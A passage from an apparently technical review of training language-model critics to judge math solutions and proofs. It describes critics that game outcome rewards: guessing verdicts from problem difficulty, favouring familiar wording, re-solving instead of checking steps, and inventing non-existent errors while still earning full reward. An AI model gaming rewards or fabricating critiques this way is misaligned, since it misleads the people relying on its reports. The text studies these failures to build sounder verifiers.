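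Shi and Jin ran PPO with and without this filter. With it, the critic's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent. The run on all problems stayed below that run, and the gap widened during training, although they show this only as a curve. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.9 percent on the same solutions, and the filtered critic overtook it in fewer than 20 training steps. These results date from April 2025. Shi and Jin also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the critic to keep, which makes AIME 2025 the fairer test. When they took a majority vote over many critiques of each solution, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 96.0 percent on AIME 2025.

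We would expect the lower curve if the unfiltered critic guessed from difficulty, but this evidence is indirect. Confirming it would require checking whether the critic accepted wrong solutions to easy problems and rejected right solutions to hard ones. The filter also changed which problems the critic saw and may have changed the balance of labels.

The filter is also loose, because it keeps a problem even when 15 of its 16 solutions are correct. A critic that accepts every solution to such a problem is right 94 percent of the time. In their work on second-order rollout, Yang and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which reduces that critic's accuracy to 50 percent.

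A critic can also guess many verdicts on the AIME test from the difficulty of the problem. In their problem-solving experiments, Shi and Jin sampled 256 solutions to each of the 30 problems from 2025. On two problems no solution was correct, and on four others only one was. A critic that rejected everything on these six problems would be right at least 99.6 percent of the time, but would miss all four correct solutions. Heimdall identified the correct solution on one of the four problems. The other three needed spatial reasoning, which its base model did poorly.

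### Hard to solve and hard to verify

Guessing from difficulty fails most often on problems that the solver gets right about half the time. Shi and Jin compared each problem's pass rate with the number of its 64 solutions that Heimdall misjudged, and found that the difficulty of solving a problem does not necessarily predict the difficulty of verifying its solutions. On one problem with a pass rate of 67 percent, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions. At that pass rate, about 21 of the solutions were incorrect, so a critic that accepted all 64 would have made only about four more errors than Heimdall.

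In a larger study, models recognised more of the correct solutions as problems became easier, but their success at rejecting incorrect solutions showed no clear trend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, asked 15 released models to judge one another's solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15.

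A critic that guesses from a problem's difficulty should accept more solutions to easy problems, including incorrect ones, so it should get worse at rejecting incorrect solutions as problems get easier. Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern, which suggests that these models did not rely mainly on this guess. However, the models had not been through the kind of training that Shi and Jin describe, and they could still learn to guess from difficulty from the training data.

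### Solutions that read like the critic's own

The wording of a solution offers another way to guess. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and perplexity measures how well it predicts a text on average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of ln p(t) over all T tokens),

where p(t) is the probability of token t given everything before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would have written. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges gave responses from their own model family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token and other responses −1.38, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

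*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested rated low-perplexity responses more highly, whether or not they had written them. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, looked for the same preference in critics of mathematics. They had Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve problems from the MATH test set, then selected 630 sets of three solutions, one from each model, that reached the same final answer to the same problem. Half of the sets were correct. A critic that judged by the problem's difficulty or by the final answer would give all three solutions in a set the same verdict, so neither shortcut could explain different verdicts within a set.

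Qwen2-7B was much more lenient with its own solutions than with Mistral's, although the problems and answers were the same. It accepted 72 percent of its own incorrect solutions and rejected 6 percent of its own correct ones. For Mistral's solutions, it accepted 33 percent of the incorrect ones and rejected 31 percent of the correct ones. Tian and colleagues summarise this with a balance indicator, the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections, which was 66 points on Qwen's own solutions and 3 on Mistral's.

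The other two critics don't simply favor their own work. Llama treated Qwen's solutions almost exactly like its own (17 and 18 points) and was much harsher on Mistral's (−30). Mistral accepted about nine in ten incorrect solutions, whichever model wrote them.

Perplexity fits the results for all three critics better. When Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, each critic's balance indicator fell as perplexity rose. However, this comparison mixes solutions to different problems, so problem difficulty could explain some of the trend. Hard problems may lead to less predictable solutions, and Zhou and colleagues found that models reject more of the correct solutions to hard problems.

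### Weighting verdicts by perplexity

To counter the preference, Tian and colleagues trained each of the three models on 5,760 solutions, divided equally among the solvers, with half of each solver's solutions correct. Accepting a correct solution earned 0.8. Rejecting an incorrect one earned 0.6, plus up to 1 for quoting the first wrong step. They chose these rewards because a plain reward of 1 or 0 encouraged the critic to answer "correct" too often, as the full reward was easier to get on correct solutions.

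They then multiplied each critique's GRPO advantage by a weight. For a critique that accepts the solution, the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the average perplexity among critiques with the same label and verdict. For a critique that rejects it, the ratio is inverted. If the average is 3, accepting a correct solution with a perplexity of 6 gets a weight of 2, as does rejecting an incorrect solution with a perplexity of 1.5, and both verdicts go against the critic's usual preference.

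The weights also apply to penalties, where they work less well. If the critic accepts an incorrect solution with a perplexity of 1.5, the weight halves the penalty, even though this is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

Finally, Tian and colleagues averaged the training loss separately over correct and incorrect solutions, so that both classes counted equally. The table gives accuracy on the 1,890 test solutions and the gap between the highest and lowest balance indicator across the three solvers. A critic unaffected by which solver wrote a solution, or how it was written, should have a gap near zero.

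| Critic | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After weighted GRPO | Gap before training | After GRPO | After weighted GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 63 | 29 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.9 | 48 | 10 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 5 | 12 | 14 |

The weighted version of GRPO raised accuracy for all three critics, though hardly at all for Mistral. It narrowed the gap only for Qwen. For Llama, ordinary GRPO had cut the gap from 48 points to 10, while the weighted version left it at 20. Ordinary GRPO had also made all three critics reject too many solutions, and the weighted version improved the balance by making them less strict.

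An experiment that removed parts of the method supports the same conclusion. Removing the perplexity weights made Qwen's verdicts more balanced but much less accurate, while removing the separate averaging made them less balanced and slightly less accurate. The perplexity weights clearly improve accuracy, but it's doubtful that they do so by removing the preference for familiar wording.

On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 38.0 with ordinary GRPO to 42.2 for Qwen, from 38.9 to 42.6 for Llama, and from 27.1 to 28.5 for Mistral. Tian and colleagues chose the version of each critic that did best on these same two benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high for every method.

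Later work suggests that perplexity only partly explains these preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, accounting for perplexity shrank the preference for models of the same family by 61 percent, but the study leaves open whether familiarity causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judge. Judges still favoured their own outputs on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no preference), but the ratio on health questions was just 1.03.

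### Scores that barely depend on the problem

A model that judges by wording may not need the problem at all. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on reward models, which read a problem and a solution and output a number, rather than on critics that write a critique and learn from an outcome reward. A solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. With the smaller of two Skywork reward models, the average accuracy of the picks was 66.5 percent with the problem included and 66.1 percent with it deleted. The solver alone scored 64.4 percent, so the reward model provided most of its benefit even without the problem.

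The loss was larger for a reward model based on Llama. When it picked from eight solutions, its accuracy was 35.2 percent with the problem and 32.2 percent without it. The solver alone reached 24.8 percent. Accuracy fell to 24.0 percent when Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with the wrong problems, so the model did use the problem when it had one. A worked solution tends to repeat the numbers and aims of the problem, so a model can find arithmetic slips and contradictions without seeing the problem itself. These models could therefore do most of their job from the solution alone, and part of that may have been real checking.

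In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tie the score to the prompt by training a second network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. They use the reconstruction error as an extra training signal for the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent.

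### What a pair of contrasting solutions leaves

Pairing one correct with one incorrect solution to each problem stops a critic from guessing by difficulty, but it can still guess from the style. If the correct solution usually comes from a strong solver and the incorrect one from a weak solver, the critic only has to recognise the strong solver's style. Tian and colleagues prevented this by balancing correct and incorrect labels within each solver's share of the data.

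Other cues remain even when both solutions come from one solver. Correct solutions are often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question, and Shi and Jin relied on this when they chose the shorter solutions to break ties between two answers. The solver's confidence is a weaker cue. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a model's certainty about its tokens ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 80 percent of the time when they answered different questions, and 58 percent of the time when they answered the same one. Contrasting pairs would therefore remove most of that advantage. A team could also match the two solutions for length or perplexity, but this would discard more data and only address the cues the team had thought to measure.

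## Critics that solve the problem again instead of checking the steps

Some critics use a shortcut called re-solving, which means working out the answer themselves, like the one that wrote "I get 33" about the shirt problem. Contrasting pairs of solutions don't make this shortcut any harder. Most models start critic training with far more practice at solving problems than at reviewing solutions, so re-solving is easy for them to learn.

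### What re-solving earns

Suppose the critic accepts a solution only when the solution's final answer matches its own. Let a be the fraction of problems it solves, and m the chance that its answer equals the wrong answer in an incorrect solution. It then accepts a correct solution with probability a and rejects an incorrect one with probability 1 − m. On balanced data, the share of right verdicts is

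accuracy = (a + 1 − m) ÷ 2.

The table shows the results when m is 0.05 (all figures in percent).

| Problems the critic solves | Right verdicts | Correct solutions it rejects | Chance the solution is correct if the answers match | Chance the solution is incorrect if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 87.5 | 20 | 94 | 83 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 50 | 91 | 66 |
| 20 | 57.5 | 80 | 80 | 54 |

A critic that solves 80 percent of the problems gives the correct verdict 87.5 percent of the time without checking any steps. The best critic in the second-order rollout experiments was correct 78.6 percent of the time.

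On hard problems, re-solving looks like verdict collapse. The critic in the last row rejects 95 percent of incorrect solutions and 80 percent of correct ones. Rebalancing the labels wouldn't help, because the critic rejects correct solutions when it can't find the answer itself. Easy problems distinguish the two, because a re-solving critic accepts correct solutions there while a collapsed one still rejects them.

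The last column shows why such a critic is of little use on hard problems. Its answer differs from the solution's seven times out of eight, and when the two answers differ, the solution is wrong only 54 percent of the time.

### When the solver and the critic make the same mistakes

The critic can match a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong. If a fraction s of its wrong answers match the solution's, then m = (1 − a) × s. In the last row of the table, s is only about 6 percent, but many models will make the same tempting mistakes, such as taxing the shirt's original price. If s were 50 percent, a critic that solves 20 percent of the problems would have an m of 0.4 and be right only 40 percent of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. For a re-solving critic, the measure J from the discussion of label balance equals a − m. Here it is −0.2, so a solver trained on these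 verdicts would learn to repeat the shared mistake.

If the critic is a copy of the solver, solving the problem again only adds one more vote. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 70 percent of the time. A copy that solves the problem again and accepts solutions that match its own answer will accept 30 percent of the correct solutions and 70 percent of the incorrect ones, so only 16 percent of the solutions it accepts are correct.

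Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this kind of change across models. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the example, it is −14 points. They ran 37 models on nine benchmarks and used the 21 that had further training after pretraining to judge solutions. Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. But compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of incorrect solutions from themselves or their model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Verifier gain was lowest when a model judged its own solutions and highest when it judged those from other families.

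A critic that solves the problem again and makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking would produce this pattern, but so would a critic that prefers familiar wording. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that gain falls as the two models' solutions become more alike, which fits both explanations.

### What a matching answer leaves unchecked

The critique "I get 33" shows whoever wrote the shirt solution that something is wrong, but not that step 2 taxes the wrong price. It may still lead to a corrected solution, because it gives the answer. Re-solving also fails on problems the critic can't solve, where a critic would be most valuable. It doesn't apply to proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

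A critic that solves the problem again and compares answers accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Outcome labels mark such solutions as correct, so the reward can favour re-solving over checking every step perfectly. Suppose half of the solutions are labelled correct, and 10 percent of those contain a flawed step. A critic that checks every step perfectly matches the label on 90 percent of the solutions labelled correct and on all of the others, or 95 percent overall. A re-solving critic that accepts 95 percent of the solutions labelled correct and 2 percent of the others matches the label on 96.5 percent overall.

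It is unclear how often flawed steps lead to a right answer. Yang and colleagues call it rare in their paper on second-order rollout, but they give no count. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues checked for such cases when they labelled data automatically. They also cut correct solutions off after each step, and kept a solution as error-free only if more than half of the continuations from every step reached the right answer. This would catch the shirt solution whose two mistakes cancel, because most continuations after the wrong tax would end at 34.

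### Signs of re-solving in published critics

There is little direct evidence that trained critics solve the problem again. The papers on Heimdall, Mirror-Critique and second-order rollout report how often verdicts are right, but not how often the critic works out its own answer. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, who prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model without critic training, to criticise solutions and stop at the first wrong step. The model often continued to the end and produced the correct answer.

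Heimdall's training prompt allows re-solving, since it requires only a verdict on the final answer. But the transcripts Shi and Jin published show the critic working through the solution. In one, the solver had answered an AIME problem about a sequence of fractions correctly once in 256 attempts. The correct solution splits each fraction into a numerator and a denominator and gives a rule for each. Heimdall derives these rules from the formula in the problem, and Shi and Jin call this forward checking. It then substitutes numbers to confirm the third term. This is an example of backward checking, their term for testing whether a result fits the known constraints. Heimdall accepts the solution "despite some initial confusion in their explanation", a leniency that the prompt encourages.

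In another transcript, the critic identifies the false assumption in a solution to a problem about a jumping rabbit. The solution treats a point one unit below the top edge of a board as if it lay on the edge. Both transcripts are selected examples, so they show that Heimdall can check steps but not how often it does.

Backward checking can also be a shortcut. To test whether x = 5 solves 3x + 5 = 20, a critic only has to put 5 into the equation. This works even on problems that the critic can't solve, but it still doesn't read the steps, just as when it solves the problem again.

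Proofs are a better test, because the critic can't compare final answers. Shi and Jin gave Heimdall ten olympiad proofs and changed the prompt to ask whether each step was correct. Experts judged two correct and eight flawed. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and found problems in seven of the flawed ones, although its training had included no proofs. Its nine correct verdicts are only slightly better than the eight a critic would get by rejecting every proof, and the sample is small.

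One of the flawed proofs reached a true conclusion, so a critic that only compared conclusions would have accepted it. The task was to prove that the players of a hockey team, who stand in a circle and repeatedly update their votes for captain, end up agreeing. Heimdall sketched its own correct argument and noted that the conclusion was right, but still rejected the proof because step 4 was wrong.

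A critic that re-solves problems makes few errors even on hard problems it can't solve, because it rejects nearly every solution to them and most of those solutions are wrong. Shi and Jin's finding that hard problems are not necessarily hard to verify therefore doesn't rule out re-solving.

The sample critique in the Mirror-Critique paper looks much more like re-solving. The problem is to find how many games 16 football teams must play so that any three teams include two that have already met. The solution gives 65. The critique approves each of the early steps shown in the paper and objects only near the end, where it says the answer should be 120 − 64 = 56. It doesn't show where 65 came from, though the full critique might, since the printed example leaves out the middle steps. It also makes a mistake of its own in step 1, where it says that the complement graph, which joins the teams that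 have not met, must contain no three teams without a link between them. The correct condition is that the graph must contain no three teams that are all linked.

The model that wrote this critique could see the reference solution, so it wasn't re-solving the problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues had told it not to mention the reference. The critic they fine-tuned on such critiques doesn't have the reference, so to write "the correct answer is 56" it must either work out the answer or make it up. Critiques written with the reference in view may therefore teach a critic to re-solve problems even before reinforcement learning begins, though nobody appears to have tested this.

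### Critique training that improves solving

If critics learn to re-solve problems, critique training should also make them better at solving, and it does. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on critiques and rewarded only its verdicts, and its average accuracy at solving problems rose from 41.6 to 48.3 percent. The 3B model rose from 13.3 to 21.7 percent and the 1.5B model from 7.1 to 13.3 percent. Training the 7B model directly on solving helped much more, raising its accuracy to 56.7 percent.

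These gains are consistent with the critics solving the problems again, but don't prove that they did. A critic that checks each step also practises algebra and arithmetic, which should help it solve problems. The smaller models solved so few problems at the start that almost any training in writing out mathematics might have helped.

The accuracy formula allows a rough test, because Yang and colleagues also measured verdicts on balanced data. The table compares their results with the formula's accuracy for a critic that only re-solves the problem, with *a* set to each model's average solving accuracy and *m* assumed to be 0.05.

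| Model and training | Solving accuracy | Right verdicts if it only re-solved | Right verdicts measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, critiques only | 48.3 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| 7B, critiques and solving | 59.3 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| 3B, critiques only | 21.7 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| 3B, critiques and solving | 43.2 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| 1.5B, critiques only | 13.3 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| 1.5B, critiques and solving | 33.9 | 64.5 | 59.6 |

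The accuracy of the 7B model's verdicts is within about two points of the formula's prediction in both cases. The smaller models fit less well. Adding practice at solving doubled the 3B model's solving accuracy, which should have raised a re-solving critic's accuracy by about 11 points, but it rose by only 2.2. For the 1.5B model, the expected gain was 10 points and the measured gain was 2.6. So re-solving could account for most of the 7B model's verdicts, while the smaller models made little use of their new solving skill when judging solutions.

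This comparison is rough because the true value of m is unknown. The verdict test also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the models' solving accuracy on the remaining problems may differ from their average.

### Rewarding the critic for steps

A critic that must name the first wrong step can't earn the full reward by comparing its own final answer with the solution's, because its answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong. The *StepWiser* critics of Xiong and colleagues judge one step at a time and see only the problem, the steps so far and the new step, so until the last step there is usually no final answer to compare with.

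They also changed what counts as a step. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces, which leaves the critic with pieces too small to judge. They trained the solver to divide its solutions into passages that each serve a single purpose. This shortened their 7B solver's average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8, with no loss of accuracy.

On ProcessBench, their best 7B critic scored 61.9. The critic from *RL Tango*, which also started from a 7B Qwen2.5 model but was rewarded only for its final verdict, scored 43.9. Even on the school-level problems from GSM8K, it scored 53.1 against 72.4. The 7B model in the second-order rollout experiments solved 78 percent of GSM8K problems before any reinforcement learning, so the critic's low score there is unlikely to come from trouble solving them. A critic that can find the answer but not the faulty step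 would get a low score like this.

The comparison isn't controlled, though. Another team trained the *RL Tango* critic on different data and together with a solver, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point gap comes from hiding the later steps from one of the critics. ProcessBench scores also depend on the setup. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 61 in the *DeepCritic* experiments but 53 in *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

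The same *StepWiser* critic's score also depended on the rule used to label steps. It scored 53.8 under the lenient rule, which needs just one successful continuation, and 60.5 and 61.9 under the two rules that account for changes in the chance of success. The lenient rule treats a step that raises that chance from 10 to 50 percent the same as one that lowers it from 60 to 55 percent.

These labels also allow a new form of re-solving, because they record how often a solver succeeds after a step, not whether the step is true. A critic could try to finish the solution from that point and accept the step if the attempt succeeds. It would then reject a true step that leads to a dead end and accept a false one that the solver usually corrects. The critic's high score on ProcessBench, which uses human labels, suggests that this isn't its main method.

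To produce example critiques for *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues had a large model criticise each step of a solution, but many of these first critiques just repeated the step's own calculation. They then asked for a second critique that either tested the step by another method or looked for flaws in the first critique, and merged the two. They kept a solution only if the second round gave the right verdict on every step. The first round had missed 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the resulting data, about one in seven. Fine-tuning on these critiques raised the 7B model's average score from 34.1 to 54.1, and reinforcement learning on step labels then raised it further. They didn't run a comparison with final-answer labels, so it's unclear how much of the later gain came from the step labels themselves.

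The critiques did help solvers correct their work. A 72B solver improved from 77.0 to 82.0 percent on MATH500 when it revised its solutions using the trained 7B critic's feedback, but fell to 76.2 percent with the untrained 7B model as its critic. The untrained model solves about 74 percent of these problems, fewer than the 72B solver does alone, so the trained critic is unlikely to have produced the whole gain by passing on its own answers.

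A critic can name the right step and still give an unsound reason. *DeepCritic* opens with a problem that asks for the least perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the smallest integer x and the sum y², so that 4x + 12 = y². Step 2 claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4, and the paper marks this step as wrong. The trained critic also names step 2, arguing that y only has to be even. But the claim in step 2 is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd, which makes both numbers divisible by 4. The critic's argument leaves out the condition that x is even. One could fault the solution for not justifying its claim, but the critic wrongly rejects the claim itself.

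### Telling the critic not to solve the problem

A simpler remedy is to forbid re-solving in the prompt. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt for the untrained models they compared with their own critic. Under this prompt, the judge may not re-solve the problem unless it trivially needs a single local derivation, and may not write a fresh full solution when the given reasoning is wrong or incomplete. The judge must also use an expected answer to find the faulty step. The template supplies only the problem and the solution, so a judge that follows this instruction has to produce the expected answer itself.

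No experiment compares the prompt with and without the ban, so its effect is unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not use the ban for their trained critic, which is based on Qwen3-4B. This critic first lists what it will check, and must not calculate or judge anything yet. It then goes through the list one item at a time and can run short Python programs. Finally, it reviews its findings and gives a verdict. One version works forward from the problem, and another works backward from the conclusion.

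Even without training, the staged procedure improved results by up to 2.6 points, on a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems. After training, the critic picked a correct solution from 128 candidates on 79.0 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the untrained model with the ban in its prompt. Without Python, the trained critic reached 77.4 percent. The full procedure used about three times as many tokens as the untrained model.

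These results don't show that the critic stopped re-solving the problems. Its reward was +1 or −1 for the verdict alone, and a Python program can solve a problem as easily as it can check a step. The candidate solutions came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that the Qwen3 family is particularly good at solving problems. If a critic solves more problems than the solver does, it can pick good solutions by comparing their answers with its own.

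### Solving as a part of checking

A critic has to do some solving, since checking that 10 percent of 30 is 3 means working it out. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics in which a separate model restates each claim, checks whether the earlier results support it, and where feasible derives it again by another route or tests it on special cases. Heimdall's sketch of a correct argument about the hockey team was similarly useful because it showed what the proof was missing.

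Skill at solving problems also tends to correlate with skill at judging solutions. Feng and colleagues had four models solve the problems in ProcessBench and judge the benchmark's solutions. The table, computed from their counts, gives the percentage of solutions each model judged correctly.

| Model | On problems it solved | On problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 | 31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78 | 61 |
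| QwQ-32B | 83 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 69 |

All four models judged solutions more accurately on problems they could solve. Part of this gap may come from difficulty, since a long, intricate problem is harder both to solve and to check. The stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, still judged about seven in ten solutions correctly on problems they had failed (right-hand column), which is evidence that they weren't only re-solving. ProcessBench normally gives credit on an incorrect solution only for naming the first wrong step. If these counts follow that rule, a model could rarely earn that credit just by comparing the solution with its own wrong answer.

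Feng and colleagues also trained a 7B model only to solve problems. Its ProcessBench score rose along with its solving accuracy. On the two easier sets of problems, the ProcessBench score rose faster at first, increasing sharply in the first 80 training steps. If the model had judged solutions only by re-solving the problems, its judging should not have improved faster than its solving. The large reasoning models in the study, which had no training on step labels, scored about 84 on ProcessBench, higher than every model with such training. The next best model, with 72B parameters, scored 78.3. But when models ranked their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10 percent of the solutions they accepted were correct.

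*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some further evidence, though less than it appears to, that models can check solutions better than they can solve problems. Three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as it wrote correctly, so the result mainly shows that these models did better than they would have by approving everything.

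Reasoning models also check their work while they solve problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73 percent from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 to 2 percent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training that rewards correct answers may therefore teach some checking too, which would explain why models that solve problems well also judge solutions well.

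A critic's own answer is useful as long as the critic then looks for the step where the solution departs from it. An outcome reward gives no extra credit for that search.

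## Critics that report errors that are not there

A critic can report a faulty step without searching for it. If it solves the shirt problem itself and gets 33, it can judge the answer of 34 wrong, but when the prompt asks for a list of mistakes, it still has to name at least one. Critique C in the shirt example falsely claims that 25 percent of 40 is 8. It earns the same +1 as critique A, which finds the actual error in the tax.

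The outcome reward discourages some invented errors. A critic that invents one in a correct solution will usually reject the solution and receive a reward of −1. But in a flawed solution, "incorrect" is the right verdict whichever step the critic blames. Training therefore teaches the critic when to report an error but not which one. If the critic's own answer makes it 90 percent sure that a solution is wrong, any complaint followed by "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and finding the real mistake can add at most 0.2.

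### What an invented error costs the reader

Someone who trusts critique C will change the sale price in the shirt solution from 30 to 32 dollars and leave the tax at 4. This moves the answer from 34 to 36, further from the correct 33. A reader who doesn't trust the critique has to check every objection, which takes an expert's time when the critique is of a research proof.

Released models raise false alarms even without critic training, and many of these alarms exaggerate something real that doesn't make the proof wrong. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models, and other models judged them. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or unusual notation as a substantive error.

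Checking proofs strictly, one step at a time, reduces pedantic objections to valid proofs but does not eliminate them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests standard models and a system built to check proofs this way on 21 research-level proofs, 11 of them valid. The standard models raised pedantic objections to the valid proofs. The step-by-step system accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs and found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid ones.

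### Unsound critiques behind correct verdicts

An outcome reward would penalise all of these false alarms because they led to wrong verdicts. But it can't detect an invented error when the rejection is correct, and few teams have measured how common such errors are.

In the Mirror-Critique project, Yang, Guo and colleagues checked by hand 30 of the critiques they had generated for fine-tuning. They found 80.0 percent sound in one set and 76.7 percent in another, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rated 83.3 and 80.0 percent sound. About one in five was unsound, even though every critique had the right verdict and the model that wrote it had been given a reference solution. The sample is small, and 24 sound critiques out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. The check also covered only the critic's training examples, so it does not measure how often the critic's own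 critiques are sound after reinforcement learning.

The rate can be much higher for a weak model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge rules on an answer after reading arguments from other models. Across several debate formats, reviewers marked 30 to 75 percent of a weak Qwen judge's correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. Stronger judges derived or evaluated the answer themselves in essentially every correct verdict.

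Kong and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale. They had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each critique with the experts' findings and assign one of four levels:

| Match with the experts' findings | Score |
|---|---|
| Right verdict and all relevant errors, with no material false claim | 1 |
| Right verdict and the first fatal error, but some omissions or minor false claims | 0.75 |
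| Right verdict, but the main error missed or buried under false claims | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but its average score on them was only 55.1 out of 100. Its correct rejections therefore averaged about 75 out of 100. This could mean that every rejection found the fatal error but had smaller faults, or that half were flawless and half missed the main error. Across the 11 models and settings tested, scores on invalid proofs averaged 12.3 points below the percentage of invalid proofs rejected.

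### A second check in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues set out to train a critic whose objections a proof-writing model could learn from, so invented errors were a serious problem. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests, mostly olympiads and team selection tests. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

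The first version of the critic learned from these scores alone. Its reward, R(score), was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians', as long as the critique followed the required format. A critic that gives every proof 0.5 always earns at least half the maximum reward, and almost any small complaint will seem to support that score. More generally, Shao and colleagues saw that the critic could earn full reward on flawed proofs by "predicting the correct scores while hallucinating non-existent issues".

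Their remedy was meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. It took four steps:

1. They trained a critic on the proof scores, as described above.
2. Mathematicians read this critic's analyses and scored their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, lists faults in the analysis, and gives a score. Its reward had the same form as the critic's.
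4. They trained the critic further with the meta-verifier's score as an additional factor.

The new reward was

R = R(format) × R(score) × R(meta).

If a proof's true score is 0, a critic that predicts 0 and reports the real gap can earn a reward of 1. A critic that predicts 0 but invents a gap earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices. A critic that finds the real gap but treats it as minor and predicts 0.5 can still earn up to 0.5. An honest critique that misjudges how serious the flaw is can therefore earn more than a fabricated one with the exact score. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them would let the fabricated critique keep its reward for the score.

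On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted scores as accurately as before. However, the average includes good proofs as well as flawed ones, and a critic can give a good proof full marks without inventing errors. For example, if half the held-out proofs were perfect and all of their analyses scored 1, the starting average on the flawed half would have been 0.70.

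The bigger problem is that the meta-verifier's scores were used both to train the critic and to evaluate it. Training should raise those scores whether the critic stops inventing errors or only learns to invent ones that the meta-verifier accepts as real. To find out which happened, mathematicians would need to grade analyses from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

The meta-verifier also learned from scores, with no check on its reasons, so it too can mark down a bad analysis for a fault that it made up. This does less harm than in the critic, because the critic's training uses only the meta-verifier's score and nobody has to act on its text. The weak point is the score itself, because the meta-verifier learned from analyses by an early critic and then had to score a critic that was being trained to get higher scores from it.

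The second check may be easier because a meta-verifier has a specific claim to test, while a critic must search the whole proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often make local errors in proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them in isolation. In a similar case in *ProofCouncil*, GPT-5.5-Pro read a proof with an unsupported central claim and partly identified the weak point, but asked only for minor revisions. Once it had also read the human referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the claim was unproved. It may have been partly deferring to the referees, though, and a meta-verifier that defers to the critic would not catch the critic's false reports.

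### Matching an expert's findings

Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier much more information. Their experts read whole proofs and recorded the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and an explanation. The meta-verifier compares the critique with this record and is instructed not to grade the proof again. It agreed with human assessors in 96.7 percent of cases. But it only works on proofs that an expert has annotated (about 2,000 for training), whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can score an analysis of any new proof.

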